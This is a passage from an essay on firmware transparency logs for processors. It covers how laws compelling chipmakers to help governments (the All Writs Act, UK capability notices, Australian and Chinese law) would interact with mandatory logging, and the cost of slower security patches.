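A chipmaker would have a stronger position under the All Writs Act if its processors rejected unlogged firmware. The cryptographer Adi Shamir said in 2016 that Apple had weakened its own argument by leaving a way to help the FBI, and that Apple should remove it. If processors required logging, a secret order for one signature would achieve nothing. The government would have to accept publication or ask the court to make the chipmaker redesign its products, a far heavier burden that would also affect customers who were not under investigation. The chipmaker could also say that every build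 technically required a log entry, which is easier to defend than removing a warrant canary. A judge might still find that the chipmaker had disclosed the order.

Benlog asked whether the law would let Apple design its phones this way. None of the American laws described earlier plainly forbids it. A British capability notice could be a greater obstacle. If a chipmaker counts as an operator, the Home Secretary might order it to keep a way of signing outside the log. Because a company cannot reduce its ability to help the government while a notice is under review, a chipmaker would be wise to adopt the design before receiving one.

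Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses would probably prevent an order to remove the check from every chip. An exception for one server might be lawful, but the chipmaker would first have to build a mechanism for making exceptions, and that mechanism could endanger other customers. China's National Intelligence Law contains no comparable ban.

### The cost in slower patches

Collecting thousands of cosignatures delays an update by only seconds. Waiting for people to inspect the code could take days or weeks, leaving customers exposed to the flaw that the update fixes. Publishing the update for inspection would also help attackers, who could compare it with the old version to find the flaw.

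*Transparency has value* recommends announcing new firmware and its source well before installation, but acknowledges that installing it quickly can help. After the BlackLotus malware appeared in 2023, cloud providers could force virtual machines to restart with patched firmware faster than most customers could have arranged it themselves.

A vendor could reduce the delay by logging a patch's hash immediately and publishing the code once most customers had installed it, much as Apple's 90-day limit allows. Until then, outsiders would know that the build existed but could not examine it. The vendor could also let emergency patches skip inspection, but a state would then ask the vendor to ship its malicious build as an emergency patch. Witnesses could limit this by cosigning an emergency patch only if the vendor offered it to every customer at the same time.
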